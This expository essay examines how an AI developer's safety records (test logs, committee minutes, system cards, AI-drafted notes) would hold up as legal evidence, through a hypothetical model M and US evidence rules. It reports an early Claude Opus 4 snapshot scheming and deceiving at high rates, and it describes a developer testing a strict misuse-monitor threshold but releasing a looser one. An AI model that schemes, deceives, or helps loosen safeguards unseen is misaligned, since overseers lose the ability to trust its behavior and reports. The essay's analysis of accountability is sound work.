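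In a capability test, the developer could benefit from submitting a less capable checkpoint, because M might then seem to fall below High. Under clause 4, the developer has already rated M High, so it would gain more by testing a strict version of a safeguard and releasing a looser one. Suppose the misuse monitor gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100. During the tests it blocks everything above 30, but customers complain about refusals, so the developer launches with a limit of 60. M's weights and the monitor's program are the same in both cases, so only the settings file shows the difference.

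When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can compute their hash and compare it with the one in the test report, if the report includes it. Most leading American models run only on servers that their developers control or rent, so users cannot make this comparison. The developer could still publish the hash, which reveals nothing useful about the weights, but outsiders would need other evidence, such as hardware attestation, that the servers are running those weights.

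### When a changed model needs new tests

Hashes make it easy to prove that two sets of model weights are identical, but this test is often too strict. A company may convert the weights to a less precise number format so that the model costs less to run. This changes the hash completely but may barely affect the model's behavior, though other changes are harder to treat as insignificant.

Testers often receive an early checkpoint because training has not finished. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, examined an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because it schemed and deceived at high rates. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card when it launched the model in May 2025. It attributed most of the behavior to the snapshot's excessive obedience to harmful system prompts, a problem it said it had not yet fixed. Apollo's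 finding was evidence about the snapshot, but it did not establish how the released model behaved. Establishing that would require results from the same tests on the final weights, or at least a record of what changed.

Meta tested one version of its Llama 4 Maverick model and released another. In April 2025 it advertised the model's score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers. That score put the model in second place, but it came from an experimental version tuned for conversation. Meta's announcement did call the version experimental, but LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it was customized. When LMArena ranked the version that the public could download, it came 32nd. LMArena measures which answers people prefer, not safety, but fine-tuning can change the results of safety tests too.

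Fine-tuning after the release raises the same problem, because the company may keep the model's name. Some methods store the changes in a small separate file, called an adapter, which the serving system loads on top of the original weights. The main file's hash stays the same even though the model now behaves differently. A deployment record that lists only the main file would not show the change.

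A change to a chatbot's instructions can affect its behavior as much as a change to the model's weights. After xAI's Grok chatbot posted antisemitic messages on X in July 2025, xAI blamed an update to code that fed instructions to the bot and said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. If that is right, comparing the weights before and after the update would not have detected the change.

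Hashes can show that something changed, but not whether the change matters, so the policy has to specify in advance which changes require new tests. Google's "material increase in performance" rule does this, though "material" is open to interpretation. Clause 4 has no such rule. A better version would require new capability tests after any further training, and new safeguard tests after any change that loosens a safeguard. If only the format changed, a short comparison of the old and new files' answers might be enough.

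### Fabricated documents

AI tools can now produce convincing recordings and documents, and courts disagree about what to do when someone claims that an exhibit is fake. In *Matter of M.S.* (February 2026), New York's highest court voted four to three that a party had not properly authenticated videos of alleged abuse. The majority pointed to the technical skills of a person who had held the videos. It gave no weight to the furniture in the videos matching the real room, because fabricated videos often build on real footage. Judge Singas objected in dissent that anyone who called a video a deepfake could now force the other side to bring in an expert. The Iowa Supreme Court took the opposite approach in the assault case, where the defendant had offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated the video.

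The advisory committee's draft Rule 901(c) tries to deal with both problems by dividing the burden:

1. The party that calls an item a fake must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone fabricated it, wholly or partly, with generative AI. A bare claim that it could be a deepfake is not enough.
2. If that party succeeds, the party offering the item must convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

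The second step is stricter than Rule 901(a), because the judge has to believe that the item is genuine before the jury can see it. In the clause 4 example, suppose the attorney general shows that the minutes file dates from August and that two committee members remember no meeting. Under the draft rule, the developer would then have to persuade the judge that the minutes are probably real. The drafters warn that a knowledgeable witness usually won't be enough at this stage, since a deepfake can fool someone who knows the speaker. That reasoning applies less to a secretary who claims to have typed the minutes, because the worry there is that the secretary is lying.

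The draft would help with only some forged company records. It defines generative AI to include systems that produce text, so it could apply to minutes or test reports that someone fabricated with a chatbot. If an employee backdated the minutes by hand, the lower standard in Rule 901(a) would still apply. Proof that an AI tool wrote the minutes would not show that they were fabricated, because many companies use such tools to write up real meetings.

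The first step of the draft would also protect people who leak documents. Because evidence is easy to fake, a company can dismiss a genuine leaked memo as a fake, an advantage that lawyers call the liar's dividend. Under the draft, the company would need some evidence of fabrication before the court looked into its claim.

The best evidence about a disputed document is often outside it. Capra's memo quotes Lars Daniel, a digital forensics expert, who recommends examining the device a photo came from to see whether the operating system's records and neighboring files fit the photo. For the minutes, an investigator could look for a calendar invitation from early June, emails circulating a draft, and backups that contain the file. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a California judge threw out a case after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted deepfake videos. One video's metadata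 listed an iPhone 6 as the camera, although the plaintiffs' account required a much newer phone. A careful forger would have changed that metadata, but changing every backup and every recipient's inbox is much harder.

Edward Cheng, a law professor whose essay Capra quotes, argues that courts need no new rule because jurors will stop trusting recordings on their own as fakes become common, and will rely instead on the witness who presents them. Capra replies that fakes would mislead many jurors before that happened, and that general distrust would not help anyone distinguish a real video from a fake one. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier raise a more basic problem in a forthcoming article, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). The rules leave authenticity to human judgment, which assumes that people can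 tell genuine from synthetic material well enough. If they can't, a higher standard of proof will help only when the judge has evidence beyond the item itself.

Courts have seen few disputes over deepfakes so far. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, surveyed federal trial and bankruptcy judges for the committee, and 931 (45%) responded. Only 15 had faced a claim that a video, photo or recording was a deepfake, and ten of those had faced just one. Of the judges who had never faced such a claim, 55% wanted the authentication rules changed, compared with five of the 15 who had, though that group is too small to prove much.

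The survey counted challenges, so it missed any fakes that nobody questioned. One judge mentioned an informant whose false audiovisual evidence had led to the indictment of an innocent person. The public record of that person's case gave no reason for its dismissal, and the details came out only when a court sentenced the informant. The survey also left out text, which makes up most of the evidence about a safety policy.

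In May 2025, the committee declined to publish the draft rule for comment but kept it ready in case problems arose, according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*. It put the question off again in May 2026. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from an advocacy group for companies and defense lawyers, describes the committee's plan for an October symposium on whether the rule was necessary. OpenAI, whose own records may one day be in dispute, warned that courts might have no reliable way to spot fakes, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (2026).

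By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Capra had estimated that the rule could take effect in December 2028 at the earliest, and only if the committee approved it for comment in May 2026. Any trial over a safety policy in the next two years will therefore take place without the rule.

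### Genuine documents with false contents

Authentication cannot show that a document's contents are true. When the committee introduced Rule 902(13), it explained that a certificate establishes only that an item is authentic, and that the other side can still object on other grounds, including hearsay.

Suppose the minutes are authentic. The secretary typed them on June 9, the company recorded their hash that evening, and nobody has changed the file since. According to the minutes, the committee reviewed passing results for all three safeguards. If the misuse monitor first passed its test on June 11, that statement was false when the secretary typed it, and examining the file would not reveal the error. An investigator would have to find it in the testing system's records or hear about it from someone who was at the meeting.

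## Hearsay and the business records exception

If the secretary testifies, the attorney general can ask how the false sentence about the misuse monitor got into the minutes. Perhaps the secretary saw a passing report for an older version of M, or took a colleague's word for it. If the developer submits the file without calling the secretary, nobody can ask the secretary about the error. The rule against hearsay addresses this situation, but it has a large exception for the routine records of a business.

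Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence defines hearsay as a spoken or written statement that someone made outside the current trial or hearing and that a party offers as proof of what the statement says. Nearly everything that people at an AI company write is therefore hearsay if the company offers it to show that it followed its safety policy. Rule 802 makes hearsay inadmissible unless an exception applies.

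### What can go wrong with a statement

In a memo published by the U.S. Courts (2014), Capra quotes a treatise that names four risks in relying on a statement whose author isn't there to answer questions. Each could explain the sentence in the minutes:

- **Insincerity.** The secretary knew that the monitor had not passed and wrote that it had.
- **Faulty memory.** The secretary confused this meeting with an earlier one about another model.
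- **Misperception.** Someone said that the monitor "should pass," and the secretary heard "has passed."
- **Ambiguity.** The secretary meant a preliminary test, and readers take the sentence to mean the final one.

Courts try to expose such errors by having witnesses testify under oath, in person and subject to cross-examination. The committee that drafted the federal rules called the idea that cross-examination works a "belief, or perhaps hope," in its notes, reprinted in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2013). It also accepted that some hearsay is better than some testimony, and that doing without evidence merely because it is second best would be foolish. It considered letting judges weigh each piece of hearsay, but decided that this would make rulings too hard to predict. The rules instead exclude hearsay in general but admit certain kinds that are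 usually reliable.

### The conditions in Rule 803(6)

*Business Records*, a chapter of a treatise on evidence, traces the business records exception to the old "shop book" rule, which let merchants prove debts from their account books. The modern version, Rule 803(6), covers any organization's records if they meet several conditions.

Someone has to make the record at or near the time of the event, although the rule sets no number of days. Minutes typed on the evening of a June meeting easily meet this requirement, but minutes typed in August probably don't.

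The information must also come from someone with knowledge of the event, though someone else can write it down. An engineer who watched the monitor's test can report the result to a manager, who passes it to the secretary, as long as they all do so as part of their jobs. The exception doesn't cover the information if its source has no such duty. The drafters' notes give the example of a police officer who, as part of the job, writes a report based on what a bystander said. In *Johnson v. Lutz* (1930), New York's highest court held such a report inadmissible. Under Rule 805, each layer of hearsay needs its own exception. If the minutes repeat a result that an outside tester mentioned on the phone, the developer may need a separate ground for admitting the tester's statement.

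Two conditions concern routine. The organization must keep the record in the course of a regular activity, and making such records must be its regular practice. Minutes meet both conditions if the safety committee meets before every major release and the secretary always takes minutes. A memo that a manager writes after one unusually tense release may meet the first condition but not the second.

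The party offering the record can prove all this through testimony from its custodian (the person who keeps it) or another qualified witness. Since December 2000, the party has also been able to use a written certificate under Rule 902(11), provided it gives the other side the same notice as for certificates of electronic records. Custodians' certificates tend to be formulaic. In a North Carolina case described by the UNC School of Government, prosecutors relied on a Wells Fargo affidavit attesting that its staff had prepared the records in the ordinary course of business, at or near the time of the events, and "with knowledge." A certificate like that shows how the company makes its records but gives little evidence that a particular entry is right.

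Even if the record meets all these conditions, the judge can exclude it if the opponent shows that its source or preparation indicates a lack of trustworthiness. According to the committee's note on this condition, also published by the U.S. Courts, the opponent doesn't always need new evidence. It may be enough to argue that the company prepared the record with a lawsuit in mind and that the record favors the company. California's Evidence Code is harder on the developer because it requires the party offering the record to show that the record's sources and preparation make it trustworthy.

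The federal rule covers opinions and diagnoses as well as events. A routine entry stating that M "falls below High" could therefore be admissible as a record of the evaluators' opinion, though the jury could still find the opinion wrong.

The minutes of June 9 would probably meet the federal conditions despite the false sentence about the monitor. The attorney general could use the testing system's record to argue that the minutes are untrustworthy, but a judge might well admit them and let the jury decide which record to believe.

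### Why routine records tend to be accurate

The exception exists partly because large organizations could prove very little without it. The Senate report on a 1936 law that preceded Rule 803(6) described a bank that employed 18 bookkeepers and made its entries by machine. The old rule required the bookkeeper who had made an entry to identify it, which was impossible. Judge Learned Hand had complained in an earlier case that under such rules "nobody need ever pay a debt" to a large enough business. The U.S. Supreme Court quoted both the report and Hand in *Palmer v. Hoffman*.

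The drafters' notes also list reasons to think such records are accurate: systematic checking, habits of precision that come from repeating a task, the business's own reliance on the records, and the employee's duty to get them right. Reliance is probably the most useful of these for judging an AI developer. If a payroll clerk enters the wrong salary, the employee complains. If an engineer records that a safeguard blocked 95% of attacks when it blocked 59%, the colleague who has to improve the safeguard next week will be working from the wrong number and may notice.

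Routine use helps keep a record accurate only in the details that colleagues rely on. A deployment form might have a "reason for exception" box that nobody reads, and staff could fill it with the same meaningless phrase for years. A record can therefore be good evidence of when a model launched without being good evidence of why.

### Palmer v. Hoffman

The leading case on the limits of the exception is *Hoffman v. Palmer*, which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit decided in 1942. On the evening of December 25, 1940, a locomotive hit the car Hoffman was driving across a railroad's tracks in West Stockbridge, Massachusetts. He was severely and permanently injured, and his wife, who was with him, died. He sued the trustees of the New York, New Haven and Hartford Railroad, arguing that the train had approached without a bell, a whistle or a proper headlight.

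Two days after the crash, an assistant superintendent of the railroad interviewed the train's engineer. Two other railroad employees and an official from the state's public utilities commission attended, though the official took only a minor part. The engineer signed a record of the questions and answers but died before the trial. The railroad offered the statement in its defense under the 1936 law and said it could prove that taking such statements was a regular part of its business. The trial judge refused to admit the statement. The jury awarded Hoffman about $25,000 for himself and $9,000 on behalf of his wife's estate.

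The court of appeals upheld the refusal by two votes to one. The majority held that the exception had never covered statements by people with a powerful motive to misrepresent, and it described the engineer's statement as "dripping with motivations to misrepresent." It compared the statement to the reports that ships' officers routinely had to file after a disaster, which courts refused to let shipowners use because they were so predictably self-serving. An earlier court had said that in these reports "the waves are almost always mountain high." Judge Clark replied in dissent that there was "hardly a grocer's account book which could not be excluded on that basis," since grocers also benefit from what they write in their books.

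The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the result 8–0 on February 1, 1943, according to Ballotpedia's *Palmer et al., Trustees, v. Hoffman, Administrator*. Justice Douglas's opinion relied less on the engineer's motives than on how the railroad used such statements. The railroad needed payrolls, accounts and bills of lading (receipts for cargo) to run trains, but it used accident statements mainly in court: "Their primary utility is in litigating, not in railroading." Douglas accepted that managers might learn something from accident reports and that the railroad might collect them regularly, but thought neither was enough. Otherwise any company could routinely record its own version of every accident and use those records in its defense without facing cross-examination.

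Lawyers have disagreed about the case ever since. According to the drafters' notes, the evidence scholar Charles McCormick thought accident reports were routine enough to admit. The drafters noted that courts had not traditionally excluded business records for being self-serving. They wrote Rule 803(6) to let judges exclude a record if the circumstances make it untrustworthy, but did not require that whoever made it had no motive to lie.

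Some courts have admitted accident reports required by statute, reasoning that the author wrote them for a purpose other than the later lawsuit. A developer might make this argument about the summaries and incident reports that SB 53 requires it to send to California. The argument would be weak in a suit under that act, because the state that receives the reports is also the one that can sue, and the developer knows when it writes them that they may lead to a penalty.

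An internal review after an incident is harder to classify. If engineers write it to find the fault and use it to change the system, the review is part of running the business. If lawyers collect the engineers' accounts to prepare the company's defense, those accounts closely resemble the statement in *Palmer*, even if the company does this after every incident. The railroad's statement was inadmissible even though an outside official was present at the interview, so an outside evaluator's presence would not necessarily make the developer's accounts admissible.

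### Working records and records for an audience

*Palmer* suggests asking who would have used a company record if nobody had ever challenged the company. Under Zhao's definition, an auditable claim names the writer of each required record, but that person's reason for writing it also matters. Errors in records that people make to get a job done cause trouble for colleagues, but when people make a record to show an audience that the job was done well, an error in the company's favor may cause no trouble.

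The table sorts a developer's artifacts this way. The last column gives the likely result in federal court if the developer offers the artifact in its own favor.

| Artifact | Use inside the company | Outside audience | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation-run records | Engineers find failures and plan further tests | Little, unless the results are already in dispute | Usually admissible |
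| Deployment tickets (requests to release, which named people approve or reject) | The release team learns what it may launch | Little | Usually admissible |
| Committee minutes | Absent colleagues learn what the committee decided | Regulators, courts and the company's lawyers | Usually admissible; more persuasive on decisions than on discussion |
| Staff messages | Colleagues coordinate work and raise concerns | Usually none | Often inadmissible, because few people send them as a regular way of keeping records |
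| Risk reports | The committee decides whether to release, if it gets the report in time | Regulators and the public, if the company publishes a version | Depends on when and for whom staff wrote the report |
| System cards | Little, since the decision to release usually comes first | Customers, journalists, regulators and the public | Probably inadmissible as proof of their contents |
| Compliance certificates | None | Regulators, customers and courts | Probably inadmissible as proof of compliance |

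Companies try to use staff messages as evidence in their own favor. In a dispute described by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of New York, the medical device maker AngioDynamics wanted to use its own emails about business it had allegedly lost. Its competitor Bard objected that the emails were not the unusually reliable kind of document the exception is meant for. An AI developer would face the same objection if it offered an email in which a manager assured a colleague that all the tests were finished.

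Risk reports can fall on either side of the division. Suppose the safeguards team sends the committee a 40-page report on June 7, and the company publishes a 15-page version with the model on June 10. The longer report is better evidence of what the committee knew, because the committee used it to make its decision. The shorter one may be accurate, but the company also had to consider how customers and critics would react to it. An outsider who could see both would learn a lot from what the company cut.

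Rule 1006 lets a court admit a summary of records that are too voluminous to examine conveniently in court, but the party offering the summary must let the other side inspect the records. A system card similarly summarizes thousands of test runs, but its readers usually can't inspect any of them.

The same distinction applies to Google's answer about Deep Think. Google said it had carried out further safety evaluations, but it made that statement for an audience, in response to a watchdog's question. If engineers used the records of those evaluations before the launch, they would be working records and much better evidence.

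In a compliance certificate, an executive attests that the company followed its policy, which is the fact in dispute. A certificate under Rule 902(11) is different because a custodian attests that a record meets the routine conditions of Rule 803(6), and the record itself still has to prove what happened.

### Statements the company can't use for itself

These limits mostly apply to a company that wants to use its own documents. Under Rule 801(d)(2), a party's own statement is not hearsay when its opponent offers it. For a company, this covers statements by people it authorized to speak, statements it adopted, and statements employees made about matters within their jobs while they worked there. The attorney general could therefore use a system card against the developer, even though the developer probably couldn't use it to prove that the tests went well. The attorney general could also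 use an engineer's message on June 9 that read, "The monitor still fails and we're shipping tomorrow."

The drafters' notes justify admitting a company's own statements against it on the basis of the adversary system, not on any guarantee of their reliability. The company cannot reasonably complain that it had no chance to cross-examine itself, and it can call its employees to explain what they meant.

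Still, damaging statements often deserve a lot of weight. An engineer is much more likely to write that message at a company that skipped a test than at one that tested everything. But Rule 801(d)(2) doesn't require the speaker to have firsthand knowledge. The engineer may not have heard that another team fixed the monitor that afternoon, so the testing record remains important.

California again differs, this time in the developer's favor. Under its Evidence Code, an employee's statement counts as the company's only if the company authorized the employee to speak for it on the subject, and employees with that authority are usually senior. An ordinary engineer's message might therefore have to be admitted on another basis. If the engineer testifies that the monitor had passed, an earlier message saying it hadn't can be admitted, because California accepts a witness's earlier contradictory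 statement as proof of what it asserts.

Federal courts used to accept a witness's earlier contradictory statement as evidence of the facts it stated only if the witness had made it under penalty of perjury, at a proceeding or deposition. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) adopted an amendment in April that drops this requirement from December 1, 2026. The change matters most for witnesses who don't work for the company. If an outside tester praises the safeguards in court after telling a friend by email that they were useless, the jury may treat the email as evidence that they were useless under the amendment.

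### An approval is an act

Some statements fall outside the hearsay rule because they matter whether or not they are true. The drafters' notes cite a case in which General Motors had canceled a dealer's franchise and wanted to use customers' letters of complaint to explain why. The letters were relevant to the company's reasons even if every complaint was unfair. The notes also exclude from hearsay "verbal acts," words that themselves change the parties' legal position, such as the acceptance of an offer.

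An approval works the same way. Clause 4 requires that "the safety committee has approved the release." If the committee approves releases by having its chair click "approve" on a deployment ticket after a vote, the click is the approval, and the ticket preserves it. The minutes are only a report of the approval, unless the company's rules make the signed minutes the decision. That report could be wrong if the secretary misremembered the vote, a risk that doesn't arise with the click because it doesn't describe anything. The developer still has to show that the ticket is genuine and that the chair was acting for the committee. If a release manager clicked the button without a vote, the click would not be the approval that clause 4 requires.

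The ticket may also contain reports, such as a comment from the chair that "all three safeguards have passed." The comment is hearsay if the developer offers it to prove that they had passed, but not if the attorney general offers it to show what the chair claimed when approving the release. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what decision records must preserve when an unsettled claim becomes an official status, would require such a record to state what it does not establish. For M, the ticket could note that the chair had relied on the safeguards team's summary and had not seen the test results. A later reader would then know not to treat the approval as a second confirmation of the tests.

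In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the OpenAI spokesperson's statement only reports what the Safety Advisory Group decided about the model's autonomy, while the group's own dated record, if it exists, might be the decision itself.

### Do these rules matter outside court?

One might object that the hearsay rule protects jurors from evidence they might overvalue, so regulators, journalists and the public can ignore it and weigh everything. Legally, this is largely right. Rule 1101 of the Federal Rules, as printed by the U.S. House of Representatives, exempts grand juries, sentencing, bail and decisions on search warrants from the rules of evidence, except those on privilege. Even in ordinary trials, Rule 807 lets a judge admit hearsay that fits no listed exception if it is trustworthy enough and more useful than anything else the party could reasonably get. A regulator would be wrong to refuse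 to read a system card because it was hearsay.

But the four risks remain when there is no jury. According to the drafters' notes, hearsay differs from other testimony only in lacking the oath, the witness's demeanor and cross-examination, and someone reading a system card has none of these. Outsiders can read everything, but they should give less weight to statements a court would hesitate to admit.

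### Writing for the record

Another objection is that once staff know a record will be evidence, they will write it with a judge in mind. Lawyers openly encourage this for board minutes. Faegre Drinker's *Board Minutes Are Not a Job for AI* (2025), a summary of an article by the lawyer Doug Raymond, quotes the advice that a secretary should tailor minutes partly to the risk that unfriendly readers will later examine them. Lawyers quoted in the ABA Journal's *Use humans, not AI, to take meeting notes, attorneys say* dislike AI note-takers partly because these tools preserve jokes and offhand remarks that could end up in a lawsuit. If regulators start demanding staff messages, people with doubts about a test may discuss them by phone instead.

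The objection is a good reason to give minutes less weight than test records, but not to dismiss all records. Staff can tailor a working record to an audience only until doing so interferes with their work. If the safeguards team enters false passes to impress a future auditor, its own engineers no longer know which safeguards to fix. They would need a second, accurate set of records, and more people would have to keep that set secret.

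Developers can build the required record into the release process. Suppose M's deployment system launches a model only if it finds a passing result for every safeguard and an approval from the committee. Staff then need the record to release the model, so people with no interest in a future lawsuit will notice if it is missing or refers to the wrong version. Someone could still enter a false pass to force the launch, so this works best when the testing software writes the result. Regulators can help by asking for records that teams already use before requiring new reports.

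### Minutes and reports drafted by an AI

Rule 803(6) requires information from "someone with knowledge," and Rule 801 defines a statement as something a person asserts. An AI note-taker is not a person under these rules, so it is unclear how they apply to minutes it drafts. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

Companies' lawyers mostly recommend that a person take responsibility for AI-drafted minutes. Debevoise's *AI Can Draft Board Minutes—But Should It?* (2025) advises the secretary to revise the draft and then adopt it as accurate, complete and fit for purpose. The law firm Jones Walker argues that raw transcripts and automated summaries become minutes only after a person has carefully curated them. If the secretary attended the meeting and checks and corrects the draft that evening, the minutes should qualify for the exception as easily as ones the secretary typed, because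 the secretary has the knowledge and used the AI as a tool for writing it down.

The argument is weaker if the secretary missed the meeting or approved the draft without reading it. The developer could still say that the information came from committee members who had personal knowledge and spoke as part of their jobs. The rule has always allowed a clerk with no personal knowledge to write down what others report. But a clerk can testify about how the notes were made and, unlike an AI system, has a duty to be accurate. An AI system can change "the monitor has not passed" to "the monitor has passed" without anyone having said so.

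Reports that an AI writes directly from test results raise a further problem, because they may have no human source. If a model reads M's evaluation log and writes that "all three safeguards passed," and nobody checks, the sentence doesn't come from a person with knowledge. It could be admitted only as machine output, with evidence that the system produces accurate results. In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules declined to recommend action on its proposed Rule 707 for such evidence and revised the draft instead. If an employee later reads the log and confirms the sentence, that employee becomes a source, but a signature alone doesn't show that the employee read the log.

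For an outsider, the unedited AI transcript of a meeting may be better evidence than the polished minutes, because it still contains what an editor might remove, such as an objection from the safeguards lead or a question that went unanswered. *AI generated notes as evidence*, by the Australian law firm Lander & Rogers, warns that companies may have to hand over AI notes, and that notes which appear to be verbatim may be especially persuasive. The transcript can contain errors, so it is best to check it against a recording if one exists. A developer that wants others to trust its AI-drafted minutes should keep the transcript, the first draft and the secretary's changes, with the date of each. If the first draft of the June 9 minutes recorded that the monitor's test was still pending, and the secretary changed this to "passed," an investigator would know to ask the secretary why.

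## Records made by machines

The best evidence that the June 9 minutes are wrong is the testing system's record, which dates the misuse monitor's first pass to June 11. Software made that entry when the test finished. Nobody can put software under oath, but American courts do not treat its output as hearsay, because the hearsay rule covers only statements made by people. Courts therefore have to ask whether the system works, rather than whether an author was honest.

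### Why a machine's output is not hearsay

In *United States v. Washington* (2007), prosecutors accused a man of driving on a federal parkway under the influence of alcohol and PCP. A laboratory had tested his blood with a gas chromatograph, which separates a sample into its chemical components. Three technicians ran the machine, but only the laboratory's director testified, using the printouts. The defendant argued that the readings were the technicians' statements, so the technicians should have had to testify.

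The Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit rejected this argument by two votes to one. The technicians did not themselves know whether the blood contained PCP, since they could only read the same printout. The majority treated the risks of bad calibration and mixed-up samples as problems of authentication. The dissenting judge thought the readings depended on the technicians' work and that the defendant had a right to question them.

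A small human action can change the analysis, as *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015) shows. Border agents arrested a man near the Mexican border, and the government charged him with illegally re-entering the United States. He said he was still in Mexico when they arrested him. An agent had noted the coordinates from a handheld GPS device, and prosecutors showed the jury a Google Earth image with a pin at those coordinates, north of the border.

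The Ninth Circuit held that the satellite image was like a photograph and made no assertion. The pin on the image did assert that the coordinates were at that spot, and it would have been hearsay if a person had placed it by hand. No witness had explained how the pin got there, so the judges typed the coordinates into Google Earth themselves. The program put a pin in the same place, and they concluded that the program had made the assertion, so it was not hearsay. The agent's testimony still mattered because the pin could have misled the jury if the agent had copied a digit wrong.

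A person's report about a machine is also a statement. In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), the US Supreme Court considered an analyst's certificate of a driver's blood alcohol level. The number came from a machine, but the analyst had also certified that the sample arrived with its seal unbroken and that the test followed the correct procedure. The machine recorded neither fact, and the Court held that prosecutors could not prove them with testimony from a colleague who had not done the test.

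An evaluation log usually mixes both kinds of entry. M's log might contain these five:

| Entry | Where it comes from | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| "Task 41: solved" | The harness compares M's answer with a key | Whether the harness scores correctly |
| "Model: M-final" | An engineer types the name | Whether the engineer loaded that file |
| "Runs 12–19 excluded, server fault" | An engineer explains a decision | Whether there was a fault, and who decided |
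| "Answer gives no useful help" | A second AI model grades M's answer | How often the grader agrees with experts |
| "Cyber capability: High" | The head of evaluations gives an opinion | The reasoning and the results behind it |

The engineers' entries and the opinion are hearsay if the developer offers them to prove that their contents are true, though they may be admissible under the business records exception. The other two entries are not hearsay.

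If an expert reads M's answer and tells an engineer that it is harmless, the engineer generally can't repeat that in court, but no rule clearly stops the engineer from repeating the same judgment from an AI grader. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor, identifies this gap in a forthcoming article, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), and proposes to close it by extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules doubts that hearsay is the right tool, because the usual remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin answers that the exceptions to the hearsay rule are surprisingly good at separating AI statements that courts should admit from those they shouldn't.

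### How courts test a system

Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate an output by describing the system behind it and showing that the system "produces an accurate result." This showing only has to meet the low standard of Rule 901(a).

Courts seldom write about the rule. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* (2026), an essay in the *Texas Law Review*'s online edition, found nineteen federal opinions from January 2020 to April 1, 2026 that dealt with authentication under it. In twelve, the court considered the evidence admissible or potentially admissible. Almost all of them concerned fairly complex electronics, such as phones, computers and GPS trackers. The party offering the evidence had relied on the rule in only two, and thirteen mentioned testimony from a knowledgeable witness as another way to authenticate the item.

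Courts varied in how much they demanded. A federal court in Mississippi would not accept movement data from a UPS truck based on certificates alone, because the certificates did not address the system's accuracy. The Eighth Circuit was satisfied with a witness who had used an Apple AirTag to track missing mail but did not know how the device worked internally. The sample is small and excludes every case in which nobody objected, so it is more useful for understanding how judges reason than for estimating how often they admit machine evidence.

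Rule 702, which governs expert testimony, is stricter. The party calling the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. If the head of evaluations testified, based on M's scores, that novices could not use M for serious attacks, the developer would have to meet all four requirements. If the developer instead submitted an AI system's report with the same conclusion, through an engineer whose only role was to start the program, it is unclear whether Rule 702 would apply.

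### Proposed Rule 707

The Advisory Committee drafted Rule 707 to close that gap. The first version, published in August 2025, applied Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert. It exempted the output of simple scientific instruments. The committee voted 8–1 to publish it, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to the law firm Proskauer. The department argued that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the new rule dealt with speculative future needs.

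The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, objected that the rule's term "machine-generated" covered phones, software and household appliances whose output courts accept every day. Other practitioners feared that the rule would require expensive experts, which would favor rich litigants, or that lawyers would use it to cause delay. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) warned that the text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. A related worry was that parties would start offering AI evidence without a human expert, but Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, wrote that "the status quo already allows this" (quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*).

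Roth's reply is persuasive and weakens the Justice Department's argument. Rule 702 plainly covers an expert who relies on AI, but its text is about witnesses, and the disputed cases have no expert witness. It is harder to say whether such cases are common enough to need a new rule. Some commenters told the committee there was no problem yet to address, while the ACLU and the New York City Bar Association said the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases.

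The redraft of May 2026 covers only products of "artificial intelligence," which it defines as systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. It ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. In M's log, the redraft would probably cover the AI grader's verdicts but not the results of a harness that only compares answers with a key. Because the redraft is this narrow, repealing Rule 901(b)(9) might leave ordinary computer records with no check on reliability. The *Texas Law Review* essay therefore advises keeping the rule for now, although the law professor Edward Imwinkelried wants to repeal it.

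The committee would have to publish the redraft for comment again, so it could not take effect before December 2029, and officials may shelve the project before then. Even if it took effect, it would not bind a California court hearing a case under SB 53. But the draft's explanatory note lists useful questions that a regulator or an auditor can already ask about any automated system.

### The Horizon case

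The British Post Office scandal shows what can happen when courts assume that a computer works. Until 2000, anyone using a computer record as evidence in an English criminal trial had to show that the computer had been operating properly. Parliament repealed that requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, criticized it as impractical. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise.

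At about the same time, the Post Office was installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office treated them as theft or false accounting. It could bring its own prosecutions, and between 1999 and 2015 it prosecuted about 700 people who ran or worked in branches.

The presumption meant that a defendant had to produce some evidence of a fault before the Post Office had to prove that Horizon worked. But a branch operator saw only that the total on the screen didn't match the cash in the till. Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of known bugs. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, asked repeatedly for information about Horizon's errors before her trial in 2010. Weeks before the trial, Fujitsu and Post Office staff had discussed a bug that caused errors in some branches' accounts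 and had noted that it might affect legal cases, but nobody told her defense. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

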